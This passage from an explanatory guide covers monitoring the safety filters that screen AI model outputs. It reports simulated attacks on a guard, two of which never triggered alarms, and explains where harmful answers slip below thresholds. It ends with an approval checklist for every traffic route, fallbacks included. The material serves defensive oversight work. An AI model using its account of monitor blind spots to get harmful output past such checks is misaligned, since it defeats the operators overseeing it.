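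Average confidence is no better. If 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful and the scores of harmful answers fall by 0.5, the average score over all traffic falls by 0.0005. Guards and probes can also be confident when they are wrong, as the earlier experiments showed.

More elaborate monitors can catch large changes without labels. When Sandoval and Topcu simulated attacks on a guard, the monitor built on their probes raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but in the typical run the new type of harm made up 11.5% of traffic by then. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs with no attack. A simpler monitor that compared the distribution of the guard's scores also detected all 100 attacks, slightly later, with no false alarms. When Sandoval and Topcu ran several attacks in sequence, two of the later ones never set off the alarm. Labelling happened only after an alarm, so nobody could tell whether those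 two had done any harm.

An operator therefore still needs to label answers, and can find more misses by choosing which ones to label. In the example with a harmful-only drop, a random sample of 2,400 passed answers would contain about one of the 43 misses. The 2,400 or so answers that scored between 1.826 and 2.326, just under the threshold, would contain about 18. The other 25 misses have lower scores, so the operator should also label a small random sample of the remaining answers. The operator should also regularly rerun the original test requests, which draw harmful answers far more often than ordinary traffic does. User reports and newly discovered jailbreaks can supply requests that the original test lacked.

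### An approval checklist

1. List every route by which a request can reach each model. Besides normal traffic, this includes rollbacks, cheaper tiers, versions that run on a phone, fallbacks after a block, retries that a user can choose, and follow-up questions that stay on the fallback model. Go through the remaining steps for each route.
2. Confirm which filters run on the route by sending test items that each one should catch, and checking the records.
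3. Check that each filter can read its input: the right tokenizer and template for a text filter, and weights fitted to this particular model for a probe.
4. Before testing, write down the lowest acceptable recall and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate for each type of harm.
5. Label fresh answers from the model on this route, with enough harmful ones to detect the smallest loss that matters. If a fallback can continue another model's half-finished answer, include some of those.
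6. Compare the scores of harmless and harmful answers with the first model's. Reset the threshold if both have moved together, and retrain or replace the filter if they have moved closer.
7. Check the new threshold on answers that played no part in choosing it. The worst end of each confidence interval should meet the limits from step 4.
8. Estimate how many harmful answers will reach users, using the mix of requests that this route actually receives. A fallback that takes flagged requests gets far more harmful ones than normal traffic does.
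9. Read the negative flips, and require zero misses in at least 300 harmful answers for any type of harm where one miss could be disastrous.
10. Store the filter version and threshold together with the model version, so that a rollback restores all three.
11. Set dates for labelling live samples and rerunning the test, and name someone who can close the route.

The operator should approve each route separately. If the main route passes and a fallback fails, the operator can make the switch and return an error instead of using the fallback until the fallback passes.
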